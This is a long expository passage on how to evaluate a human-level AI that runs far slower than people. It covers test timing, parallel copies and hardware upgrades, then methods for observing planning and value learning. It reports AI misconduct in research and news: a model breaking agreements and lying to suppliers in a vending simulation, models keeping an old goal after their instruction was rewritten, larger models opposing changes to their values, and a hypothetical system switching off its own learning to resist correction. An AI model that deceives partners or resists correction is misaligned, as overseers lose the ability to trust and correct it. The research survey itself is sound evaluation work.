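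Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that a slow agent will get many zero results at first, and that its score after a fixed testing time will be less reliable than a fast agent's. They allow the examiner to start with a longer time slot if they already know something about the system. An evaluator who has measured the slowdown factor could start with a slot long enough for one action, which would remove nearly all the empty rounds.

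A second version of the test counts actions instead of seconds, so a slow system and a fast one that behave identically get the same score. The first round has one action, and each later round has 1.5 times as many as the one before, rounded up: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on. Completing the 93-action round takes 272 actions in total, or about three days at *s* = 1,000.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recommend running the timed version first and then the untimed one. A bad result followed by a good one would mean the system is intelligent but very slow. The timed test seems a waste of time if the evaluator already knows the system is slow. They also suggest using the recorded rewards and times to calculate separate scores for intelligence and speed, which takes only one run.

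The test has had little practical use. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, tried early prototypes on people and on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. Both are far faster than the slowest systems the test is supposed to handle.

### The limits of parallel copies

An evaluator with a saved state of the system and enough hardware can run several copies on different tasks at once. With three copies at *s* = 1,000, the test that separates 20% from 80% takes 75 days on average instead of 202. With eleven copies, the evaluator can complete a fixed-length test in a single round of 42 days, and further copies make the verdict more reliable but no faster.

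Even a task that copies can partly share speeds up only so far. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that has to run in sequence limits what parallel processing can achieve, a limit that *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) applies to today's largest machines. If *f* is the share of the work that the copies can divide and *k* is the number of copies, the job becomes faster by a factor of

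1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

If only half of a task can be divided among copies, even a million copies would not quite double the speed, so 42 days would become about 21. Conversations are among the hardest tasks to speed up this way, because each reply depends on the one before. The anytime test is also hard to speed up, because its last slot takes a third of the total time. Running every round at once could therefore save at most two-thirds of the time, and the test could no longer adjust its difficulty to the rewards.

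The same conflict arises with adaptive questions. Several copies that answer at once can't wait for each other's results, so a set of questions chosen in advance is often more practical. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how to build such a set by adding, one at a time, the question that most reduces the uncertainty about earlier models. Some of these questions will probably be uninformative for the new system. A compromise is to choose questions in batches, such as three questions for three copies, and use the answers to choose the next batch.

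Parallel testing can also bias the results if successful runs finish sooner than failed ones. The first results to arrive will then contain too many successes, and the evaluator may stop too early. It is safer to wait for the whole batch or to count results in the order the tasks were assigned.

### Starting now, waiting or moving

When a task would take years and copies can't shorten it, the evaluator may be better off waiting for a faster computer. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when this pays, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They were at the Steward Observatory in Arizona, and noted that the paper had taken two days to write. They assumed that the computing speed available for a given price doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. If a job would take *N* months on today's computer and the owner waits *w*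 months before buying a new one, the job is finished after

*w* + *N* × 2^(−*w*/18) months

At this rate, speed grows by about 1/26 per month. A month's delay therefore shortens a 26-month job by about one month, and there is nothing to gain by waiting. It shortens a longer job by more than a month, so waiting pays until the job would take only 26 months. The best wait is

*w* = 26 × ln(*N*/26) months

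The ten-minute conversation at *s* = 1,000,000, which Billy Brown raised as an objection in 2000, takes 19 years on fixed hardware. The best plan is to wait 4.7 years, buy a computer that is 8.8 times faster and hold the conversation over the next 2.2 years, finishing after about 6.9 years in total.

*Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on modelling stars, takes from this the rule that nobody should attempt a calculation of more than 26 months on current technology. But the rule assumes that a job has to finish on the computer where it started. If the evaluator can save the system's state and move it, the conversation can begin today and speed up with every new machine. With continuous moves, it ends after

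26 × ln(1 + *N*/26) months

which is about 4.9 years for the same conversation. More than half of it takes place in the last 18 months.

| Job | Fixed hardware | Best wait, then one machine | Start now and keep moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute conversation at *s* = 100,000 | 1.9 years | 1.9 years (no wait) | 1.4 years |
| Eight hours of work at *s* = 10,000 | 9.1 years | 5.3 years | 3.6 years |
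| Ten-minute conversation at *s* = 1,000,000 | 19 years | 6.9 years | 4.9 years |
| Eight hours of work at *s* = 1,000,000 | 913 years | 15.2 years | 13.1 years |

Moving never saves more than 26 months compared with the best wait, however long the job, but it produces partial answers early, which an evaluator might find useful. Nobody can move a system continuously, but moving less often adds little time. If the evaluator buys a new machine every 18 months, the million-fold slower conversation takes 5.6 years and three moves. For a series of shorter tasks, each new task can start on the latest machine, so the evaluator doesn't need to move a running system. The test that separates 40% from 60% at *s* = 1,000 would then take about 2.3 years instead of 4.2, but the 202-day test would hardly benefit.

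These figures assume that speed keeps doubling at a steady rate, which may not continue. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same kind of calculation, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) argues that growth is slowing gradually, and cautiously predicts another 20 years of growth. If speed doubled every three years instead, the 19-year conversation would take 10.7 years with the best wait and 7.3 years with continuous moves.

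More transistors also don't guarantee a faster answer. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* points out that the number of transistors per chip has kept growing, while the number per processor reached its practical limit around 2005. A system that can split its thinking across more processors will benefit from new chips, but one that must work step by step may gain much less. Before planning to wait for new chips, the evaluator should therefore run a short task on an old and a new machine and compare the times.

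## Observing long-horizon planning at reduced speed

Long-horizon planning means choosing present actions for the sake of results many steps later, and revising those choices as things change. Running without pause, a system at *s* = 100 needs 167 days for a project that takes a person 40 hours, and a system at *s* = 1,000 needs about 4.6 years. Three weeks of observation cover an eighth of the project at *s* = 100 and about an eightieth at *s* = 1,000. An evaluator of a very slow system therefore has to look for planning in the beginning of the project or in pieces of it.

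*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. On a long project, the system must also keep going and repair the plan when something goes wrong. Evidence for these abilities arrives at very different times. The figures in the table are calculated rather than measured, and assume a 40-hour project that starts with an hour of planning.

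| Evidence | Human working time until then | At *s* = 100 | At *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished plan | 1 hour | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| First day's work | 8 hours | 33 days | 11 months |
| Response to a problem halfway through | 20 hours | 83 days | 2.3 years |
| Finished project | 40 hours | 167 days | 4.6 years |

A slow system produces its plan early in a long project, but repairs to the plan come later. To see a repair within a few weeks, the evaluator has to cause a problem near the start of the project or start the system partway through it.

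### Judging the written plan

The evaluator can ask the system and several competent people to plan the same project, giving each the same human-equivalent time. A system at *s* = 1,000 needs almost 21 days for half an hour of human-equivalent work. Each plan should list the steps, their dependencies, what could go wrong and how to respond. Experts then rank the plans without knowing who wrote them.

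The project should be unusual, because a fluent plan may impress the experts even if the system has only adapted a familiar template. It should also contain a trap, because *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that language-model agents that pick the next step by how good it looks now frequently choose steps with poor long-term outcomes. The trap might be a cheap supplier who can't deliver the quantity needed in step eight. If the system has to choose the supplier first, the experts can tell from the plan alone whether it looked that far ahead.

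The main weakness of this method is that a system may write a good plan and then not follow it. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) tested how strongly a plan shows up inside a language-model agent by swapping the plan for another during household tasks in a text game. The swap's effect on the model's internal activity was 4.1 times weaker at the second action than at the first. An agent can still reread a written plan, so the evaluator should check that the plan stays in the agent's notes and that the agent goes back to them.

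*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) points out that written reasoning also often fails to reflect how a model reached its answer, but that the model does rely on it when a task is too hard to solve otherwise. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how hard a task must be. Language models had to find paths through networks of points without writing down intermediate steps, and the best of them managed up to eight steps. If a slow system has similar limits and writes out a sound plan with twenty steps that depend on one another, it probably needed the writing to produce the plan.

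### Simulated calendars

In a simulated calendar, days or weeks pass between actions, so the system soon meets the consequences of its decisions. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, has a language model run a simulated vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the model acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so it couldn't stock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. The model had lost track of what had already happened, so a good business plan would not have prevented this failure.

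Vending-Bench 2 covers a full simulated year and averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. It adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. In the summer of 2026 its makers, Andon Labs, had three models run competing machines for a simulated year and email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The model also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

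A high balance after a simulated year is good evidence that a model can keep a business going, but weaker evidence that it can plan, since undercutting competitors day by day can also make money. *AutoVend* (2026) illustrates this by simulating a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit costs money. A program that followed fixed stock-keeping rules did better than four of the five language-model agents tested. The evaluator should therefore run such a program in the same simulation, and look for planning only where the model does better than the program.

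*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an undated web summary, puts one run, which covers a simulated year, at 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If a person needed a minute per message, a system at *s* = 1,000 would take between 5.7 and 11.4 years to finish the run. In three weeks it would send 30 messages and reach somewhere between the second and fourth simulated day. In the published excerpt of Sonnet's failed run, the first urgent email was message 193, well beyond those 30.

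Having the system make fewer decisions per simulated year shortens the test. With six decisions a year, each worth five minutes of human thought, a simulated year takes about three weeks at *s* = 1,000. But the simulation then has to handle the daily work, including the deliveries that Sonnet lost track of. Such a test can show whether the system foresees distant consequences, but it reveals little about whether the system can keep a long job organized.

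### Changing one fact in a saved state

A saved state lets the evaluator find out what the system would have done if one thing had been different:

1. Save the system partway through the project.
2. Make three copies. In one, change a fact that matters only for a later step. In another, change a fact that doesn't matter. Leave the third as it is.
3. Write down in advance how a planner's next steps should differ.
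4. Run all three for a step or two and compare.

Suppose the project is a one-day workshop with ten steps, where step two is to book a room and step nine is to set up a demonstration. If the evaluator changes the demonstration to include a 900-kilogram robot, a system that plans ahead will book a ground-floor room, while one that deals with each step as it comes will book the same room as before. Changing the robot's colour should not affect either system's choice.

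Richardson and colleagues describe a similar test for people and machines, the mid-task perturbation probe. It introduces new information partway through a solution and scores whether the solver revises the approach. They also argue that when their code fails a test, today's coding agents revise their plan but not their understanding of the task. An evaluator could check for both kinds of revision by adding a second kind of change, such as news that a rival workshop has already announced the same speakers for the same day. The sensible response might then be to change the workshop's purpose, which choosing a different room would not do.

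The method fails if the changed fact matters immediately, because a system that never looks ahead would react to it too. It can also fail if the new fact stands out enough to prompt the system to think about step nine, so the evaluator should put it in a document among many others. This is easy if the system keeps its knowledge of the project in files. In a simulated brain, nobody would know which synapses to change, so the evaluator would have to tell the system the new fact directly.

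Chance can also produce the expected result. If the system books ground-floor rooms half the time for no particular reason, three copies will show the predicted pattern one time in eight. With nine copies, three of each kind, the probability falls to one in 512.

### Looking for plans inside the system

Researchers have looked for plans in the internal activity of neural networks, which could in principle reveal a plan before the system acts on it. They mainly use probes and interventions. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict one piece of information, such as a future move, from the network's activity. In an intervention, researchers overwrite part of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes.

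The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that learned the game through trial and error. They used probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before playing, the routes became more accurate, as expected if it used the time to plan.

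They then edited the routes in levels with a short way and a long way to the goal, changing the network's activity so that it represented the long way. The network took the long way in 56% to 99% of levels, depending on the type of level and the part of the network they edited. Random edits of the same size made it take the long way in only 4% to 34% of levels, so the plans influenced what the network did.

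*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a related network contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. An evaluator who saw only these first moves would probably think it was lost. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a network can erase the last few steps of a planned route so that another route can replace them, which repairs the plan before anything has gone wrong on the board.

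Chess networks look ahead too. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual search program. A probe could read the player's best move after the opponent's reply from the network with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the information stored on that later move's destination square made the network much less likely to find the right first move, with an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The study used hard puzzles that the network had solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

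But a system can look ahead correctly and still make the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which a chess network ranked the right move first at an intermediate stage of its computation but ended up choosing a different one. The look-ahead worked normally, but the late stages favoured safer moves, and most of the puzzles called for a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An internal plan is therefore evidence that a system can plan, but not that it will act on the plan.

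### Rhymes and other plans in language models

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features (patterns of internal activity) for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 random poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

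Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They ran a simpler test on 23 open models, shifting the internal activity at the end of the first line towards another rhyme. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in small models. For example, Gemma 2 9B replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light".

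Two other studies found less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if the planned word also shapes the words before it so that they fit. The largest model they examined internally, Qwen-3 14B, passed a short version of this test by writing "an" instead of "a" because it was about to write "accountant". In couplets, the researchers could often change the rhyme, but the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words did. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models use the information about the rhyme at the line break. Probes could read this information in the larger models of all three families. But when Ma and Rui replaced it with information about another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of its couplets. The other models kept relying on the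 last word of the first line.

The results conflict partly because the three groups intervened in different places and set different standards. The groups agree that the rhyme can influence a line from some distance. Ma and Rui's result is the most useful warning for an evaluator because it shows that information about the future can be present and readable but have no effect. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but counting like this requires no plan.

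Internal plans in language models also seem to be short. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The probes decoded the next action correctly in 66% of cases, but the next five actions in only 7.3%. Guessing would give 25% and 0.1%, so the probes did detect some trace of the longer sequence. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also found a short planning horizon while models write out their reasoning. If a slow system works like these models, an evaluator will find most of a 40-hour plan in its notes.

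Internal methods are also less practical for a slow system because they can require many examples. Ma and Rui used 1,200 couplets to train and test their probes. If a person needs a minute to complete a couplet, a system at *s* = 1,000 would need 2.3 years to complete them all, or a little over eight days with a hundred copies. Bush and colleagues used 4,000 Sokoban levels. Interventions can need fewer examples, but the evaluator still has to know where in the system to intervene. An evaluator may have to develop the probes on a smaller, faster relative of the system and hope that they transfer.

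### A ten-step project after two steps

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to plan the workshop and ten minutes for each of its ten steps. The first step is to fix the date and budget, and the second is to book a room. Three simulated weeks pass between steps. At *s* = 1,000, ten minutes of human work take almost seven days, so the plan is ready after about a week of real time and the second step is finished after about three. The whole project would take 76 days.

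| Method | Result after | Possible conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the plan | 7 days | The plan is as good as those of people who had ten minutes | Whether the system follows it |
| Simulated calendar | 21 days | The booking fits the date and budget, and the system coped with one early problem | Whether it copes with later problems |
| Changing one fact | 21 days | A fact about step nine changed the choice of room | Whether it remembers step nine when it gets there |
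| Looking inside | 7 to 21 days, if working probes exist | The system represents later steps, and they influence its choices | Whether it acts on the plan throughout |

The early problem could be that the price of every suitable room doubles after step one. The system then has to change the budget, the date or the number of guests, and the evaluator can see whether it also corrects the later steps that depend on what it changed. To test the changed fact, the evaluator saves the system after step one and runs copies of it through step two at the same time, so this adds no time to the three weeks.

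If the system passes all of these tests, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that it makes plans and that they affect its early actions. A failure is less conclusive. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that two language models followed their own plans more closely as their context grew, so the first two steps might make a system look worse at planning than it would later. *Plans Fade Fast* suggests the opposite, at least for a plan that the system doesn't reread. The two papers studied different tasks, and neither tested a slow system.

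### How success falls with task length

All of this evidence still leaves room to doubt that the system would ever finish the workshop. Long projects mostly fail in the middle, when the system forgets details, lets small errors accumulate, or gives up. A good plan and two good steps are weak evidence that it would avoid these failures.

Seeing a slow system complete the first two steps of a ten-step plan is weak evidence that it can complete the rest. A system that completes each step with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, completes all ten 60% of the time, while a system with a probability of 80% per step does so 11% of the time. Yet the first system gets through the first two steps 90% of the time and the second 64% of the time, so two successes raise the odds that the evaluator is watching the better system by a factor of only 1.4. The ability to repair failures matters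 just as much, because the 80% system would also reach 95% per step if it noticed and fixed three-quarters of its failures. But in 64% of runs nothing goes wrong in the first two steps, so the evaluator would have no failure to watch it repair.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, accuracy on two sets of questions fell rapidly as the number of steps an agent had to plan increased, but fell more slowly when the agent tried out a few steps in advance before choosing one. Attempts that make good early progress also often fail. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) lists results on 30 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 80.9% of the way to a solution on average but completed only 40% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra got 82.2% of the way and completed 28%. If a completed task counts as 100%, their failed attempts still got about 68% and 75% of the way on average, respectively. An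 evaluator who saw only the first half of these attempts might have expected most of them to succeed.

### Starting in the middle

The evaluator can reach the later steps sooner by starting the system partway through the project. A person or a faster AI first completes the workshop project, and the evaluator saves the files, messages and notes after every step. Ten copies of the slow system then each start at a different step. At *s* = 1,000, the copies finish all ten steps in a week, although each does only one.

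These partial runs are especially good for testing repair, because the evaluator can choose starting points where something has already gone wrong. The notes could give the wrong date for the room, or the caterer could have cancelled. Sonnet's failure in *Vending-Bench* would also make a good starting point, where the system has ordered goods that haven't arrived and the machine is almost empty. If a person needs a minute per message, a system at *s* = 1,000 can write 30 messages in three weeks, which should be enough to see whether it checks the delivery or starts writing to a support team that doesn't exist.

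Partial runs give only a rough estimate for the whole project. If nine of the ten copies succeed, the true success rate per step could be anywhere from 56% to almost 100% (95% confidence interval), so the chance of completing all ten steps could be anywhere from near zero to near one. With 90 successes in 100 starts, the chance of finishing is between 14% and 61%. Both estimates assume that failures at different steps are independent, but a system that forgets the budget in step four will probably do worse in every later step.

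A copy that starts at step eight also works from notes that it didn't write. Its results may be too good, because the notes are tidy and it hasn't had seven steps in which to confuse itself, or too poor, because the system might have understood its own notes better. The evaluator can check this at step two, where both starting points are available, by running some copies from the system's own state and others from the prepared one. If the two groups perform differently, the evaluator should interpret the results for later steps with caution.

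Persistence over all ten steps remains untested. To test it, the evaluator can leave one copy running after the three weeks end, and that copy will either finish the workshop or fail to around day 76. Anyone who has to make a decision before then should at least leave room to revise it when the result arrives.

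## Observing value learning at reduced speed

A system may finish a ten-step project in a way that nobody wanted. Value learning means forming a model of what people want from evidence and feedback, and coming to act on it. Soares (2015) argued in *The Value Learning Problem* that AI systems will have to learn values in some way like this, because people can't write down everything they care about. He also argued that an AI could understand exactly what its makers intended and have no motive to do it, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction but don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

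Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe value learning as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only aim is to get the person what she wants, but at first only she knows what that is. In their example the two make office supplies, and her reward is

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. The person can make two items. The robot expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher. She makes two staples, so the robot concludes that θ is below 1/3 and acts as if it were 1/6, the average of the remaining values. It can make 90 staples, 50 of each item or 90 paperclips, which at θ = 1/6 are worth 75, 50 and 15, so it makes staples.

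### Knowing, updating and acting

An evaluator could test whether this robot knows what she wants well enough to predict her next choice, whether it changes its estimate if she says she needs paperclips after all, and whether it makes what she wants once it runs the factory alone. A system can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Slowness also affects each test differently, as the calculated times in the table show.

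| Question | Test | One copy at *s* = 1,000 | Twenty copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it know what people want? | 20 separate judgements of two minutes each | 28 days | 33 hours |
| Does it update when corrected? | 50 successive corrections of five minutes each | 174 days | 174 days |
| Does it act on what it has learned? | 30 successive decisions of ten minutes each | 208 days | 208 days |

The judgements should be about cases that people have already decided and the system has never seen, such as which of two complaints a landlord should deal with first. No answer depends on another, so twenty copies of the system can answer them in parallel. The result is still rough, because if the system agrees with people in 17 of 20 cases, its true rate of agreement could be from 62% to 97% (95% confidence interval). The evaluator also has to know how often people agree with one another, since no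 system can agree with everyone in a divided group.

Corrections are harder to test because each one builds on those before it. The thirtieth might make an exception to the twelfth, and the evaluator can't test whether a system handles that exception if it has never received the twelfth. In three weeks, a system at *s* = 1,000 gets through six corrections, while at *s* = 100 all fifty take 17 days. At *s* = 1,000, the evaluator could run ten copies at once, giving each five of the fifty corrections and a written record of the earlier corrections. This also takes about 17 days if the copies need no extra time to read the record. It would show how each copy handles five corrections, but no copy would have worked through all fifty.

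Testing a single correction is much quicker. Suppose the system writes to a charity's donors, and the director tells it not to contact them on Sundays. The evaluator gives this correction to some copies and withholds it from others, then asks all of them about new cases. A good learner might ask about Christmas Day and keep writing to suppliers on Sundays. If the correction takes five minutes at human speed and a new case takes two, the test takes about five days at *s* = 1,000, however many cases the evaluator tests in parallel.

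The evaluator should include corrections that conflict with the system's current values. Soares imagines a system that values cheap robots imitating happy people and can foresee that more training data would make it value them less. If it can also switch off its own learning, it may do so, because the correction would make things worse by its current values. Accepting a new rule about Sundays doesn't show how a system would respond to such a correction.

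People can save time by teaching well. In the office-supplies game, a person whose θ is 0.49 likes staples very slightly better. If she makes two staples, a robot that takes her choice at face value makes 90 more, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each item, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences, and the robot did better after demonstrations chosen to teach. Good teaching matters more for a slow system, which can take in only a few demonstrations. But the evaluator should also include some ordinary behaviour, because most people won't choose their actions to teach the system.

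A slow learner also has to ask the right questions early. Soares worries about a system that spends a week asking its programmers about wind patterns and another week asking about elevation, and asks whether people need brains only after the programmers have lost interest. At a slowdown of *s* = 1,000, two weeks of the system's own time take 38 years of real time.

### Choices between pairs of outcomes

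Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what language models themselves prefer. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made them pick one. They asked in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ and a spread σ that best explained the choices:

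P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in value into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and *x* is worth 1 more than *y*, the model should pick *x* about 76% of the time.

The larger models were more consistent. Fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, which is relevant to how they might respond to correction. However, these answers were about hypothetical futures, and no model actually resisted a change.

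The method suits a slow system fairly well because the questions are short and separate. Still, 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. If a person needs ten seconds per pair, a system at *s* = 1,000 would need almost 40 years to compare them all. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some pairs, choosing each batch to include outcomes with similar estimated values or few comparisons so far. An evaluator could also shorten the list to, say, twenty outcomes. These form 190 pairs, or 380 questions if each pair is asked in both orders, which would take 44 days on one copy of the system and just over two days on twenty copies.

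Such a ranking shows what the system prefers, which may differ from what it thinks people prefer. The evaluator could give other copies of the system the same pairs and ask which outcome its operators would choose. If the second ranking matches the operators' own and the first doesn't, then by its own account the system knows what they want but prefers something else.

Forcing a choice can make a system appear to have preferences it doesn't have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the case. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. An evaluator of a slow system might leave out the neutral options because a neutral answer takes hours and adds little to the ranking, but could then mistake indifference for a value.

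A system can also state a choice without having to act on it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose, and found that the models shared similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. Choices made under this requirement are better evidence of what a system will do, but they take much longer to collect, since at *s* = 1,000 a one-hour task takes almost 42 days. The evaluator could stop each copy as soon as it starts the task, provided the copy expected to finish.

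### Learning in training

The learning described so far happens while the system is running, from what people tell or show it. The system may have learned much more in training, when its developers adjusted its internal settings. If the developers saved versions of the system during training, the evaluator can study this learning without waiting for it to happen again, however slow it was. With ten saved versions and twenty copies of each, the evaluator can collect twenty judgements from every version in 33 hours and see how the system's knowledge of people's wishes changed throughout training.

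Training can also improve the values a system states without making it act on them more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played people drawn from US census data. Its agreement with the assembly on paired choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of open-ended questions on which it named its own highest-valued option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

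Testing saved versions of a system can't replace testing how it learns while running. The system might learn well from its developers' training but ignore a user who tells it that it has misunderstood.

### Goal drift

A system can also learn a goal correctly and then gradually stop pursuing it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment fund. Four language models each managed the fund, with instructions to either maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Over 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year, emails from investors and news articles pushed the model towards the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the share of the budget that the model put into companies that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share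 with it. A fall from 80% to 60% is a drift of 0.2.

With a plain instruction, drift reached between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift in every case. Arike and colleagues then had the models earn money first, as a means of lowering emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes kept a few it should have sold.

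All the models drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying wrong ones. With a slow system, an evaluator could easily mistake delay for this kind of drift, because a system that hasn't sold a stock may not have had time to decide yet. The evaluator should therefore pause the fund while the system thinks, and count the system's decisions rather than days.

Time itself doesn't seem to cause drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-earning phase with filler text of the same length, the models mostly drifted much less. When they replaced the models' earlier actions with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of such sentences. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that breakdowns in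 the simulated vending business showed no clear link to how full the model's memory was. If a slow system works the same way, it should drift after about as many decisions as a fast one, but at *s* = 1,000 the evaluator will wait a thousand times longer. If each quarter takes a person ten minutes, such a system needs three weeks for three quarters, and 1.4 years for 64 quarters plus the ten that follow.

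In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same fund, and almost none drifted over 30 quarters. They then gave each model the record of a run in which the weaker GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it take over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued drifting immediately, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An evaluator could give a slow system such a record and learn something about how it responds to earlier drift from its first two or three decisions, without waiting for a full run. This test would not show whether the system would ever drift on its own.

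The shortcut also depends on fast reading. At the rate of the earlier runs, thirty quarters in the fund come to roughly 32,000 words. Language models read text much faster than they write it, but a simulated brain that read a thousand times slower than a person would need almost three months to read that much. A summary would be quicker to read, but it would leave out many of the repeated actions that may cause the drift.

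Menon and colleagues also tested correction directly. After each model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instruction to demand low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may have missed the change, or noticed and ignored it. An evaluator can find out which by asking a separate copy what its current goal is, so that the question doesn't remind the copy under test.

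Asking a model what its goal is takes little effort and is sometimes informative. In the experiments of Arike and colleagues, models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often at the end. But several of the newer models recognised the right goal after a long temporary phase and still didn't fully act on it, putting new money into the right stocks but keeping the old ones. Stable answers don't guarantee stable conduct either. GPT-4o mini's answers to paired choices hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues put the questions at ten points in a long record of software work, yet it drifted badly as a fund manager. The two tests differ, though, because the software record contained no pressure to change and the questions were about the model's own preferences, not a goal that someone gave it.

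When a slow system does drift, its notes may show why. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures. In one, the goal disappears from the text the model works with. In the other, the goal is still there but is no longer connected to the right object. In the charity example, the rule about Sundays might be missing from the notes, in which case the system needs a reminder. Or the system might have kept the rule but started applying it to suppliers, in which case the rule needs to be clearer.

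The choice of goal also matters. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents break some constraints much more readily than others when two values conflict, and it identifies the agent's own values as one likely factor. An evaluator with time for only three decisions should therefore use the paired choices to find a goal the system dislikes, and test that goal first.

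### The difference in pace

Nobody has observed people working with a human-level AI a thousand times slower than they are, so what follows is reasoning rather than a finding.

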